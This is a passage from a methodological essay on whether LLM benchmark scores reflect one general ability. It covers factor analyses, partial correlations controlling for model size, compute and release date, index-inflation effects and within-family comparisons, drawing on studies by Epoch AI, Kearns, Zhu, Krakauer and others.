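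Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as some evidence, though not very strong, for the contingent world, in which developers have to improve each ability separately. Burnham gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though even that data could produce skills that generalise well.

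The evidence is weak for reasons beyond its borderline significance. The models at each end of the second component come from one developer and share data and methods, so the component rests on something close to a single comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. One would also expect such a component from a mixed causal graph, in which one ability drives every skill and some specialised training bypasses it. Above all, the second component doesn't show what causes the first. By construction, it covers only the variation that the first leaves over, so the half that the first accounts for could still come from one ability or many.

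Newer data suggest that the pattern was real. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI of Claude models with their indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, do better at software engineering than their general index predicts. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both score within a point of their general index. Anthropic working harder on mathematics could explain this, but the scores don't show what changed in training.

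The table with the most benchmarks in these surveys also has a strong first dimension and a weaker second one. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from recent releases. Scores were available for 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23%). They describe the table as approximately rank two. In a table of exactly rank two, each model has two numbers, each benchmark has two weights, and each score is the sum of the model's numbers weighted by the benchmark's weights.

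The first test hid some known scores, filled the gaps using a method that allows a set number of dimensions, and compared the results with the hidden scores. The error was lowest with two dimensions and grew with more. The second test used blocks of the table with no missing scores, ranging from 4 benchmarks and 42 models to 13 benchmarks and 6 models. The first component accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in these blocks, and the first two together for 91% to 98%. The larger percentages are less impressive than they look, because six models can differ in at most five dimensions, regardless of the number of benchmarks.

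All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first dimension, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret as general capability. The second dimension separates benchmarks of coding and long documents from benchmarks of competition mathematics and web search. It partly resembles "Claudiness", since four of the five models at its coding end are versions of Claude and mathematics is again at the opposite end. But here web search, an agentic task, is also at the end opposite Claude. Age may also contribute to the split, since the five models at the coding end all came out in 2024 or 2025, while two of the five benchmarks at the other end are mathematics contests from 2026.

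Two dimensions were enough for useful predictions. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used older models' scores and five of the new model's own scores to predict the rest. The median error was 4.8 percentage points. Observational scaling laws, which forecast a skill from scores on other benchmarks, rely on the same regularity. Predictions like these would succeed under either explanation. In world A, for example, five scores would show roughly how far along the trend a model was, and its other scores could be predicted from that position.

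"Rank two" is the amount of structure the available scores can support, and the true amount may be higher. Each additional dimension requires estimating another number for every model and every benchmark, and with three-quarters of the scores missing, the estimates soon become too poor to help. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, calls a smaller version of this table "estimation-limited" because too few of its models have scores on the same benchmarks. Smola also counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variation in three other tables. It took two for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.

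The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones are real. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks and, using a more generous rule than the comparison with random tables, kept eight factors, with names such as long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. Zhu's stricter rule kept only one, yet three factors predicted scores on the four work-related benchmarks slightly better than one did. The improvement was about 4% of the variance with the linear methods that worked best, but one factor predicted better with methods based on decision trees. There is therefore probably some structure beyond a single dimension, though how much is uncertain. As Thomson's dice showed, knowing the number of factors would not establish what causes the correlations.

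### Three further sources of inflation

Besides dates and sizes, a survey's design can raise its correlations, for example when researchers correlate an index with the benchmarks used to compute it. The 15 benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey have a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, and Epoch AI notes that it expects high values because the index uses each of these benchmarks as input. Even if four tests are unrelated, their average correlates with each of them at 0.5, since each test makes up a quarter of it.

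Including a test in an index inflates its correlation with that index much less when the index has many tests that already correlate strongly with each other. Suppose an index is a plain average of 15 tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.73. Each test then correlates at 0.86 with the index and at 0.84 with an average of the other 14, so most of the rise from 0.73 comes from averaging rather than from the overlap. With only four tests in the index, the two correlations are 0.89 and 0.81.

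Both cases are relevant to the ECI, although it is not a plain average. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks in the current fit, while its *Overview* gives 41 benchmarks. No model takes all 59, and a model needs only four informative scores to qualify. For models with so few scores, the index partly repeats whichever benchmark a researcher compares it with. Refitting the index without that benchmark would solve the problem. Zhu did this in the prediction tests, estimating the factors from eleven benchmarks each time to predict the twelfth. The invented test of tracking characters' knowledge doesn't have this problem, because it was never part of the index.

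Filling in missing scores before computing correlations can also create correlation between benchmarks. For the analysis that found "Claudiness", Burnham filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models on the missing benchmark, giving closer models more weight. A model with no score on a vision test would get the score typical of models with similar results elsewhere. That score would agree with the model's other scores because it was derived from them, even if the model's vision was unusually poor.

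Filling in missing scores can inflate a correlation. Suppose, as a simplified case, that two skills correlate at 0.5 and half the models have no score on the second. If a researcher fills those gaps with the best linear prediction from the first skill, the correlation across all the models rises to 0.63. The true relation is no stronger, but the predicted scores lack the scatter that real scores would have.

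The strong first dimension doesn't depend on filling in missing scores. Zhu filled in nothing and still found it, and it explained a larger share of the variation than in Burnham's analysis, perhaps because the benchmarks were more alike. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked their first dimension against the reported scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. However, using only complete rows selects for models that somebody thought worth testing on every benchmark, so Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96 entries.

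The remaining source is the choice of benchmarks. Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists "unsaturated, and widely used" among the qualities Epoch looks for, where "unsaturated" means that models have not yet reached the top scores. If every model scores close to zero on a benchmark when it comes out, the benchmark barely distinguishes between models, so its correlations are weak or erratic. Two years later, newer models might get half the questions right while older ones are still near zero, and the scores then mostly separate new models from old. Two benchmarks with this history will correlate highly, even if one tests geometry and the other form-filling.

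Popularity adds to the effect because developers can train specifically for well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges. When they do, each new model scores better for reasons that may have little to do with general ability. Developers also have little reason to advertise skills that don't improve between releases, so these tables probably underrepresent such skills. Epoch AI includes older benchmarks and runs many tests itself, which limits selective reporting of scores but not the selection of which skills to test. This bias is hard to estimate because doing so would require scores from unpublished tests.

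## Controlling for model size, compute and release date

Researchers rarely have enough models of the same size and date to compare them directly. Instead, they can estimate how much of each score an input such as release date predicts, subtract that amount, and check whether the residuals still correlate. For instance, a 2026 model's residual on a mathematics test is its actual score minus the score expected of a model from that date. If two skills are linked only by release date, a model that is unusually good at one for its date should be only average for its date at the other. In large tables of benchmark scores, this adjustment lowers the correlations but leaves most of them positive. Date or size alone therefore can't explain the correlations, though unmeasured inputs could still account for the rest.

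### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation between two sets of residuals. The research group in the earlier example would fit a straight line predicting the first skill's scores from release date, then subtract the predictions from the actual scores to get the residuals. It would do the same for the second skill and correlate the two sets of residuals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this procedure that can control for several variables at once, and a variant that converts the variables to ranks before the regressions.

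With only one control, a formula gives the same result from three ordinary correlations. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between the two skills, and *r*₁ₜ and *r*₂ₜ their correlations with date. Then

partial *r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₜ*r*₂ₜ) / √((1 − *r*₁ₜ²)(1 − *r*₂ₜ²))

The product *r*₁ₜ*r*₂ₜ is the correlation the two skills would have if date were their only connection, so the numerator is the part of the correlation that date doesn't account for. The denominator adjusts for the residuals varying less than the original scores.

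Suppose two skills correlate at 0.90 and date accounts for 84.2% of the variation in each, so that each correlates with date at 0.918. Date alone would then produce a correlation of 0.842 between the skills. The partial correlation is the remaining 0.058 (0.90 − 0.842) divided by the share of variation that date doesn't account for, 0.158 (1 − 0.842), which gives 0.37. Date accounts for nearly all of the original correlation, but the partial correlation is still 0.37 because the small remainder is divided by another small number. The drop from 0.90 to 0.37 is therefore a poor guide to how much of the correlation date explains.

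When date predicts the scores this well, small changes in the input correlations also change the partial correlation a lot. If each skill correlated with date at 0.90 instead of 0.918, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and at 0.94 it would be 0.14. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With twenty independent models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.10 to 0.70, and it would take about thirty models for the interval to exclude zero.

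### Model size

Kearns used this approach to control for the number of parameters. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face that used the same tests for every submitted model until it closed in March 2025. After dropping 181 models with missing results, Kearns had 4,395, all open, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. They had scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its creators chose them. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas.

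A straight line would fit these scores badly, since small models score at the level of guessing and no model can exceed 100%. Kearns therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each task:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(log *n* − *β*)))

Here *n* is the number of parameters and *c* is the score from random guessing, such as 0.5 for a question with two options. The constant *β* sets how hard the task is, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise with size. The ECI uses the same curve, but without a floor for guessing and with a model's capability in place of the logarithm of its size.

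Model size predicted scores on some tasks much better than others, accounting for 52% of the variation in one and 12% in another. Before adjusting for size, rank correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from lists. After Kearns subtracted what size predicted, the average fell to 0.48 and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the leading dimension accounts for, fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. A comparison with random tables suggested five factors before the adjustment and six after, though the sixth was marginal.

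Size probably accounts for about half of the original correlation of 0.64, even though controlling for it only lowers the correlation to 0.48. If size explained 31% of the variation in every task, near the middle of the range that Kearns found, the formula above would produce this drop. Size would then account for 0.31 of the original 0.64. This calculation is rough because the tasks differ and the formula assumes linear relationships.

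The other half could come from a general ability or from inputs that the number of parameters doesn't capture. Two models with seven billion parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of the text they learned from. The sample makes this problem worse because many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography*, an analysis of the same leaderboard. Kearns kept all of them. If one developer's base model is unusually good for its size at all 19 tasks, the many models derived from it will be too, so the residuals can correlate mostly because of that developer's data and methods.

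### A factor model that includes size

Kearns's main proposal is to put size into the factor model itself. An ordinary factor model has the form

*B* = *LF* + *E*

where *B* is the table of scores, *F* contains each model's values on a few hidden capabilities, *L* is how strongly each task depends on each capability, and *E* is error specific to a task. Since size doesn't appear in the equation, one of the hidden capabilities can turn out to be little more than a stand-in for it. The "structured capabilities model" makes the capabilities depend on size:

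*B*′ = *L*[*w* log *n*] + *E*

The coefficients *w* set how much each capability rises with the logarithm of size, though individual models can be more or less capable than their size predicts. *B*′ is the table of scores after a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curve.

An ordinary five-factor model fitted to the raw scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory, a proxy for model size.

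A third version of the model undermines this conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the shares. All three large factors in the structured model also still correlated with size. How dominant a general factor looks can depend on the scale of the scores, even when the models and tasks stay the same.

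Adding size to the model of the transformed scores improved its fit by some measures and worsened it by others. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that weigh accuracy against complexity, were both better for the version with size; the AIC, for which lower is better, fell from 222,038 to 218,743. Four measures of how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations became slightly worse. One of them, the comparative fit index, fell from 0.984 to 0.978, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is likely because the structured model relates size to the 19 tasks through only five capabilities. Social scientists have conventional limits for three of the four measures, including this index, and all three stayed within them.

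The evidence from prediction is weak. Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to predict the scores of the top 20% on the missing task. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. It beat the principal components method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but chance could easily produce a difference like this (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error between these two methods comes from one task, in which the model uses an account of a person's day to work out when they could have done something else. The poor result for size alone is more informative because it shows that scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about a model that its number of parameters doesn't.

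Hardy and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the general factor is real and that model size improves performance mainly through it. They used six benchmarks from the leaderboard, including BIG-Bench Hard, and assumed a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They estimated how each factor changes with size while controlling for the type of fine-tuning and for who contributed the model. The general factor rose by 1.05 for a tenfold increase in parameters, and this estimate was very stable. Among the benchmark factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose substantially (0.52). The other five changed by between −0.08 and 0.13.

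In both analyses, the leading dimension of these scores is closely related to model size, but the two papers label it differently. Their statistics can't show which label is right. In Hardy and colleagues' statistical model, the general factor captures whatever all six benchmarks have in common. The model shows a strong effect of size on the general factor and almost none on the others, but it would show the same pattern if larger size improved six separate skills by similar amounts.

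### Release date

Developers of the most capable models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu controlled for release date instead. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the scores. The leaderboard had 421 entries, or configurations, with enough results to include, but the main analysis used only the 96 with complete scores.

Zhu measured the first factor's share of the common variance, which is the variation that benchmarks share with each other. Zhu extracted three factors because with only one, the share would be 100% by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and a curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (*R*² = 0.505). Zhu then regressed each benchmark on date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals.

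This regression subtracts the product of two benchmarks' correlations with date from the correlation between them, as in the numerator of the partial correlation. The first factor's share would collapse if the factor were only a shared trend, and wouldn't change if the factor were unrelated to date. The share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, with a 95% interval for the fall of −5.3 to 32.7 points. The 96 configurations therefore don't clearly show that date affected the share, but they don't rule out a very large effect either.

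Zhu decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 points would be substantial, and reported a smaller one. Zhu had based that threshold on a misreading of Kearns, believing it showed that correcting for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%, and later acknowledged the mistake but kept the threshold. The result also depends on how models are counted. When each base model was counted once, which left 89 models, the first factor's share of the common variance started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points, above the threshold.

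Zhu could also control for compute in the 58 models whose training compute was known. The first factor's share fell by 16.5 points when controlling for date alone, but by only 9.3 points when controlling for both date and compute. Zhu suggests that later models are also larger, so the two controls account for the same variation. This explains why compute would add little, but not why the fall became smaller. A regression on both variables removes at least as much variation from each benchmark as a regression on date alone. The share can still rise if compute removes more from the second and third factors than from the first, and with only 58 models the difference could easily be noise. Either way, the result is poor evidence that compute has no effect beyond that of date.

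After the adjustment for date, Zhu's comparison with random tables still supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four benchmarks of professional work and software tools grouped on one of them. But the three factors were strongly correlated, with two of the three pairs at 0.67 and 0.72, so the grouping looks more like a variation on one main dimension than a separate ability.

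Zhu's prediction test, which hid one benchmark at a time, provides stronger evidence about release date. For the four work-related benchmarks, release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variation in the hidden scores, while a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77%. If skills shared only a trend over time, the other benchmarks would help only by indicating a model's release date, so they couldn't predict better than the date itself. A shared trend alone is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap, even allowing for the small sample.

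Three factors did slightly better still, accounting for 81%. They reduced squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), with each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks. The gain was about as large for the eight academic and technical benchmarks, so it reflects general structure that one average misses rather than a special ability for professional work. These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that works well when predictors overlap, and a second linear method gave almost the same gain. But with two methods based on decision trees, the average beat the three factors by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods predicted worse overall, which is a reason to trust the linear ones more, but because the benefit depends on the choice of method, it is not firm evidence of how many abilities there are.

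### Removing too much or too little

Zhu notes that newer models really are better, so date is not just noise. If there is one general ability, companies increase it by using more compute, more data and better methods. Controlling for date then removes most of the growth in that ability along with any misleading trend, which is over-adjustment. In the earlier three-world example, date accounts for 84% of the variation in world B's general ability, so a researcher who controls for date has to judge the ability from the remaining 16%. In the extreme case, where every company improves the ability at exactly the same pace, models of the same date don't differ in it, and the partial correlation is zero even though a single ability is behind every score.

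Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much real progress is associated with release date, apart from growth in compute. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they regressed MMLU-Pro scores on estimated training compute, release period and developer. Methods that spread across the field reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. Controlling for release date removes the effect of these methods, which under the single-ability explanation are part of what raises the ability.

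The opposite error is under-adjustment, which happens when a control misses part of the common cause. This may happen because companies don't publish the figures needed to measure it. Mertens and colleagues, for example, calculated compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text, but outsiders often have to guess one or both of those numbers for a commercial model. Models with published figures may also differ from the rest.

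Even small errors in a control matter when it is a strong predictor. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.842 only because compute accounts for 84.2% of the variation in each. Controlling for true compute would bring the partial correlation to zero. But if the group has only estimates that correlate with true compute at 0.95, each skill correlates with the estimates at 0.872, and the partial correlation is 0.34. That is almost as high as the 0.37 in the worked case above, so slightly inaccurate compute figures alone could produce a partial correlation of about that size.

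Controlling for release date with the wrong trend shape can also leave unrelated skills correlated. Zhu removed a straight-line trend, although an S-shaped curve fitted the first factor a little better. If two unrelated skills both improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again over the same period, models released at a given time would fall on the same side of the straight line for both skills, so the two sets of residuals would correlate.

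Other inputs aren't recorded in the data. In the full sample of Mertens and colleagues, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained at least 14% in every sample, and 32% to 47% was specific to individual models. Even among models from the same developer, with period and compute held constant, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture or type of fine-tuning. They attribute this to training data, compute and tuning methods that the leaderboard doesn't record.

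If such differences affect many skills at once, they produce a residual correlation, as in the earlier world C but with data quality, for example, in place of compute. Some of the differences seem specific to one skill. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with difficult mathematics problems instead of MMLU-Pro, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. But they analysed the two benchmarks separately, so their results don't show whether a model that is unusually efficient on one is also unusually efficient on the other.

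Under-adjustment and over-adjustment bias a partial correlation in opposite directions, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of a general ability. Kearns's 0.48 and Krakauer's 0.71, the average left after he removed a linear date trend from five benchmarks, are good evidence that neither size alone nor a linear date trend alone makes skills rise together. They are much weaker evidence for a single ability. Controlling for more variables would reduce under-adjustment, but it would worsen over-adjustment if those variables also raise a general ability.

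### Subtracting the index itself

Controlling for the capability index instead of the inputs creates negative correlations between the benchmark scores' residuals when the index consists of the same benchmarks. These correlations would appear even if one general ability explained all the original correlations, so they aren't by themselves evidence of trade-offs between skills.

Suppose the index is the average of five benchmarks, and a model scores 10 points higher on the first than its general ability would suggest, but as expected on the other four. The extra 10 points raise the average by 2. Once the index is subtracted from each score, the model's score appears 8 points too high on the first benchmark and 2 points too low on each of the others, even though those four scores were as expected.

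The same thing happens with any number of benchmarks. Take *K* benchmarks with equal variance, every pair of which has the same correlation, and subtract from each score the model's average over all *K*. Each model's residuals now add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. That variance consists of *K* equal variances, *v*, and *K*(*K* − 1) equal covariances, *c*:

*Kv* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c* = 0

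The correlation between any two residuals, *c*/*v*, is therefore −1/(*K* − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. The original correlation cancels out, so the result is the same whether the benchmarks correlated at 0.2 or at 0.9. Regressing the scores on the index instead of subtracting it gives the same residual correlation, because the regression slope is 1 when the benchmarks are equally correlated.

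Psychologists know this effect from questionnaires that make people rank statements against each other, so that a higher score on one scale always means a lower score on another. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same average correlation of −1/(*k* − 1) among the *k* scales of such a test, and warns that the effect distorts results most when the true correlations are positive. AI benchmarks are such a case. Krakauer removed the first principal component from five benchmarks, found an average correlation of −0.24, and took it as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the average alone is close to the −0.25 that the formula gives for five benchmarks.

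The effect shrinks as the index includes more benchmarks. With equal weights, the built-in correlation would be −0.07 for 15 benchmarks and −0.025 for 41. But some models have an ECI based on only four informative scores, and for an average of four benchmarks the built-in correlation is −0.33. When the original correlations are unequal, the correlations for individual pairs can be well above or below the built-in value, so researchers should compare them with that value rather than with zero.

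### Testing one skill

A research group testing whether a skill correlates with general capability should start with an index that excludes the test of that skill, refitting the index if necessary. The group should also exclude close variants of the test, because an index that includes another test of the same skill still partly measures that skill.

Next, the group should put the scores on a suitable scale, such as ranks or a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, since Kearns's results show how much the scale can matter. It should then regress both the skill and the index on release date, allowing for a curved trend, and on the logarithm of compute where reliable figures exist. The correlation between the two sets of residuals shows whether models that score higher than expected on the index, given their date and compute, also score higher than expected on the skill.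 The result is more convincing if it changes little when the group leaves out one developer or one family of models at a time. The group should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families, since related models are not independent.

To find out whether the skill varies in ways that general capability doesn't explain, the group needs a second, differently constructed test of the same skill. Residuals from a single test aren't enough, because they also contain luck and the quirks of that test. The group can regress each test's scores on an index that excludes both tests, then correlate the residuals. If models that do unexpectedly well on one test also do unexpectedly well on the other, the skill varies in ways the index doesn't measure.

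*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for fine-tuned language models. It takes a model's scores on two test sets that differ from its training data and subtracts from each the score predicted from its performance on familiar data. The correlation between the residuals shows whether doing better than expected on one test set goes with doing so on the other. Because the score on familiar data is separate from both test sets, the subtraction doesn't create a negative correlation.

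Controlling for a general capability index can still leave a positive correlation between two tests, because no index measures general capability perfectly. Suppose tests correlate only through one general ability, and every pair correlates at 0.73. The residuals of two tests will still correlate at 0.19 after controlling for the average of four others, and at 0.07 after controlling for the average of fourteen others. Researchers should therefore use as broad an index as they can and run the same calculation on pairs of tests that measure different skills. If two tests of how well models track what characters know have residuals that correlate at 0.4, while the residuals of unrelated pairs correlate at about 0.1, the skill probably varies separately from general capability. If the unrelated pairs also reach 0.4, the index is probably too noisy, or the pairs share an input that the index doesn't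 capture.

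## Comparing models of the same generation, family or base

Researchers can also control for an input by comparing only models that share it. Zhu advises comparing models within one release window, so the research group in the earlier example could take the models from a single half-year and check whether those with higher index values are also better at tracking what characters know. The group could also compare models from one developer, or fine-tuned versions of one base model. In most such comparisons, skills still rise together, though among versions of the same base model, the ability to follow instructions varies largely independently of other skills. Low correlations within a group are hard to interpret because narrowing a sample lowers correlations even when a single ability drives every skill.

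### A separate intercept for each group

To combine several generations in one analysis, a researcher can fit a regression in which each generation *g* has its own intercept, *a*_g:

skill = *a*_g + *b* × index + error

The slope *b* is the same for all generations, while the intercept allows a whole generation to be better or worse at the skill than its index values suggest. Averaging this equation over a generation and subtracting the average from each model's equation removes the intercept:

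skill − generation's average skill = *b* × (index − generation's average index) + error

Fitting a separate intercept for each generation gives the same slope as subtracting each generation's averages from both scores and pooling the differences. This removes everything the models of a generation share, including unmeasured inputs. The researcher also doesn't have to decide whether progress over time followed a straight line or a curve.

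How much confounding the comparison removes depends on how the models are grouped. Models from the same half-year have nearly the same release date but can differ greatly in compute, as in world C. Models from one developer share many methods and much of their data, but the developer's large models still get more compute than its small ones. Only versions of the same base model have identical compute, text and architecture up to the end of pretraining.

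A pooled correlation can vanish or even reverse within groups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The following invented scores show both cases for nine models from three generations:

| | Index | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 models | 104, 110, 116 | 18, 24, 18 | 28, 20, 12 |
| 2024 models | 124, 130, 136 | 48, 54, 48 | 58, 50, 42 |
| 2026 models | 144, 150, 156 | 78, 84, 78 | 88, 80, 72 |
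| Correlation with the index, all nine models | | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with the index, within each generation | | 0 | −1 |

Across all nine models, each extra point on the index is associated with 1.3 more points on skill B, but with 1.3 fewer once each generation has its own intercept. Real models could show this pattern if training budgets grew from one generation to the next, improving every skill, while developers within each generation had to split a fixed budget between skill B and the skills in the index.

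In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) report a reversal on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, have a rank correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, but warn that such negative correlations are specific to the population of models. The choice of the 188 may also have contributed, since selecting models can create a negative correlation. Other pairs of benchmarks are much more stable. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, for example, correlate at 0.96 across the whole leaderboard and at 0.88 to 0.97 in seven subpopulations.

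The regression above also assumes that the slope is the same in every group, which may be false. Hardy and colleagues let the slope of scores on model size vary with the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture and the type of fine-tuning. They measured the reliability of the average slope by dividing its square by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. The result was 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of their average. When slopes differ this much, a researcher should look at the slope in each group before relying on the average.

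### Four periods of releases

Krakauer compared models released in the same period. His full table covers 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with model release dates from February 2019 to December 2025, but more than half its cells are empty. Only 22 models have scores on all four benchmarks used in the comparison by period: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variation |
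|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the correlation peaked while every laboratory was training ever larger models on more data, and fell once they began to specialise. It was lowest after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. These models gained most on hard mathematics and science, while older methods still did well on tests of knowledge.

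This account is plausible, but the samples are far too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.43 across four independent models runs from −0.91 to 0.98. The interval for 0.90 across eight models runs from 0.53 to 0.98, and the interval for 0.73 across seven runs from −0.05 to 0.96. The usual formula gives no interval for three models. Averaging over six pairs of benchmarks helps only a little because every pair uses the same few models. Krakauer calls the results provisional and says the data from the last period cannot confirm a second factor.

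Krakauer is more confident about the decline between the two middle periods. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark and seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that a trend over time cannot explain this fall because there is almost no trend within six months. But the earlier of the two periods lasted thirteen months. In world A, where skills have only the date in common, two skills would correlate at 0.28 over thirteen months and at 0.08 over six. The longer period also covered a wide range of capability, which raises correlations. It included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks.

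There is better evidence that skills correlate among models of similar date. In both middle periods, Krakauer's first component was larger than in almost all of 10,000 randomly shuffled versions of the table, even with seven models. He calls this "the strongest evidence against a purely statistical G" (G is the general factor). It is good evidence against world A, especially for the six-month period. But either a general ability or differences in compute could produce this result, and Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models.

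His data also show how pooling can hide a change. When he added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the components, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. In the last period alone it was 64%, but the older models kept the pooled figure high.

Krakauer also removed a straight-line trend over release date from each benchmark, using the 19 models with all five scores. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. He reports that removing the trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The correlation probably fell by more than that, because a first component with a 90% share and nearly equal weights implies an average correlation of about 0.87 among five benchmarks. Krakauer also gives 0.82 as the average for a different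 set of eight benchmarks.

The share after this adjustment is 77%, the same as within the six-month period. Krakauer says the two match because both methods remove the trend. The match is weak support for this explanation, because the same reasoning should apply to the period before that six-month period, where the share was 92%, and each period has seven models.

When Krakauer removed the first component instead of the trend, the average remaining correlation was close to what removing a component produces on its own, but some pairs of benchmarks were far from that value. The residuals of MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 and those of GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while those of GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. This suggests that difficult reasoning tasks form one cluster and more routine calculation and coding tasks form another.

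The clusters are only partly stable. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 across the two middle periods, while the one between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed (−0.74 and −0.77). In the analysis with four benchmarks, four of the six pairs kept the same sign, and all four were negative. Krakauer takes this as evidence of real trade-offs between skills, but with four benchmarks the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of −0.33, so negative signs in both periods are unsurprising.

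A single model can also change the results. Krakauer considers the "Great Rotation" his most consequential finding. In it, the first component rotates by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 enters the sample, which he connects with models beginning to use tools. But removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, so the finding depends mostly on one model. The change is also small, since two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

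### Versions of the same base model

Comparing versions of one base model controls for pretraining much more strictly. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) identified the original base of 3,360 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each had scores on six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, the hardest level of MATH, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

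One dimension still dominates when models share a base. The first component accounts for 76% of the variation across the whole leaderboard, and for 63% to 91% among versions of each of the eight most common bases. Differences in pretraining can't cause the variation within a base, because all its versions share the same pretraining.

But these percentages don't show that all six skills improve together. Jin and colleagues appear to have used raw scores, so the benchmarks on which the versions differ most, such as IFEval, have the most influence on the first component. Some versions also score below their own base because of bad fine-tuning. A few models that fine-tuning has made worse at everything can produce a strong correlation, even if good fine-tuning doesn't improve every skill.

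Jin and colleagues then looked for causal relations among the skills, using more than 1,500 models based on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Their method relies on two main assumptions. The first is that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of three hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. The second is that the capabilities have the same causal order for every base model, in which each capability can affect those after it, although the strengths of the effects can differ.

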